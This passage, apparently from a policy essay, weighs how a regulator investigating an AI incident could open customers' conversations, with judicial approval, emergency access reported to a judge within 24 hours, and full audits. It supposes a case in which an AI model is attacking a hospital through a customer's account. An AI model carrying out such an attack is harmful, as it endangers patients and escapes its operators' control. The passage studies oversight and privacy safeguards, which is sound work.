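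The objection is stronger for customers' conversations. If the connection records suggest that the model is currently attacking a hospital through someone's account, the regulator should be able to open that account's recent conversations immediately, but it should have to tell the judge within 24 hours and delete its notes if the judge disagrees. The custodian would record emergency searches like any others, and the auditor would check all of them instead of a sample.

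Some investigations would still be slower than under rules copied from Section 702. A judge might take a week to decide on the six accounts, or refuse to let the inspectors open one that turned out to matter. For an intrusion that happened two months earlier, a week's delay seems acceptable in exchange for leaving 494 customers' conversations unread.
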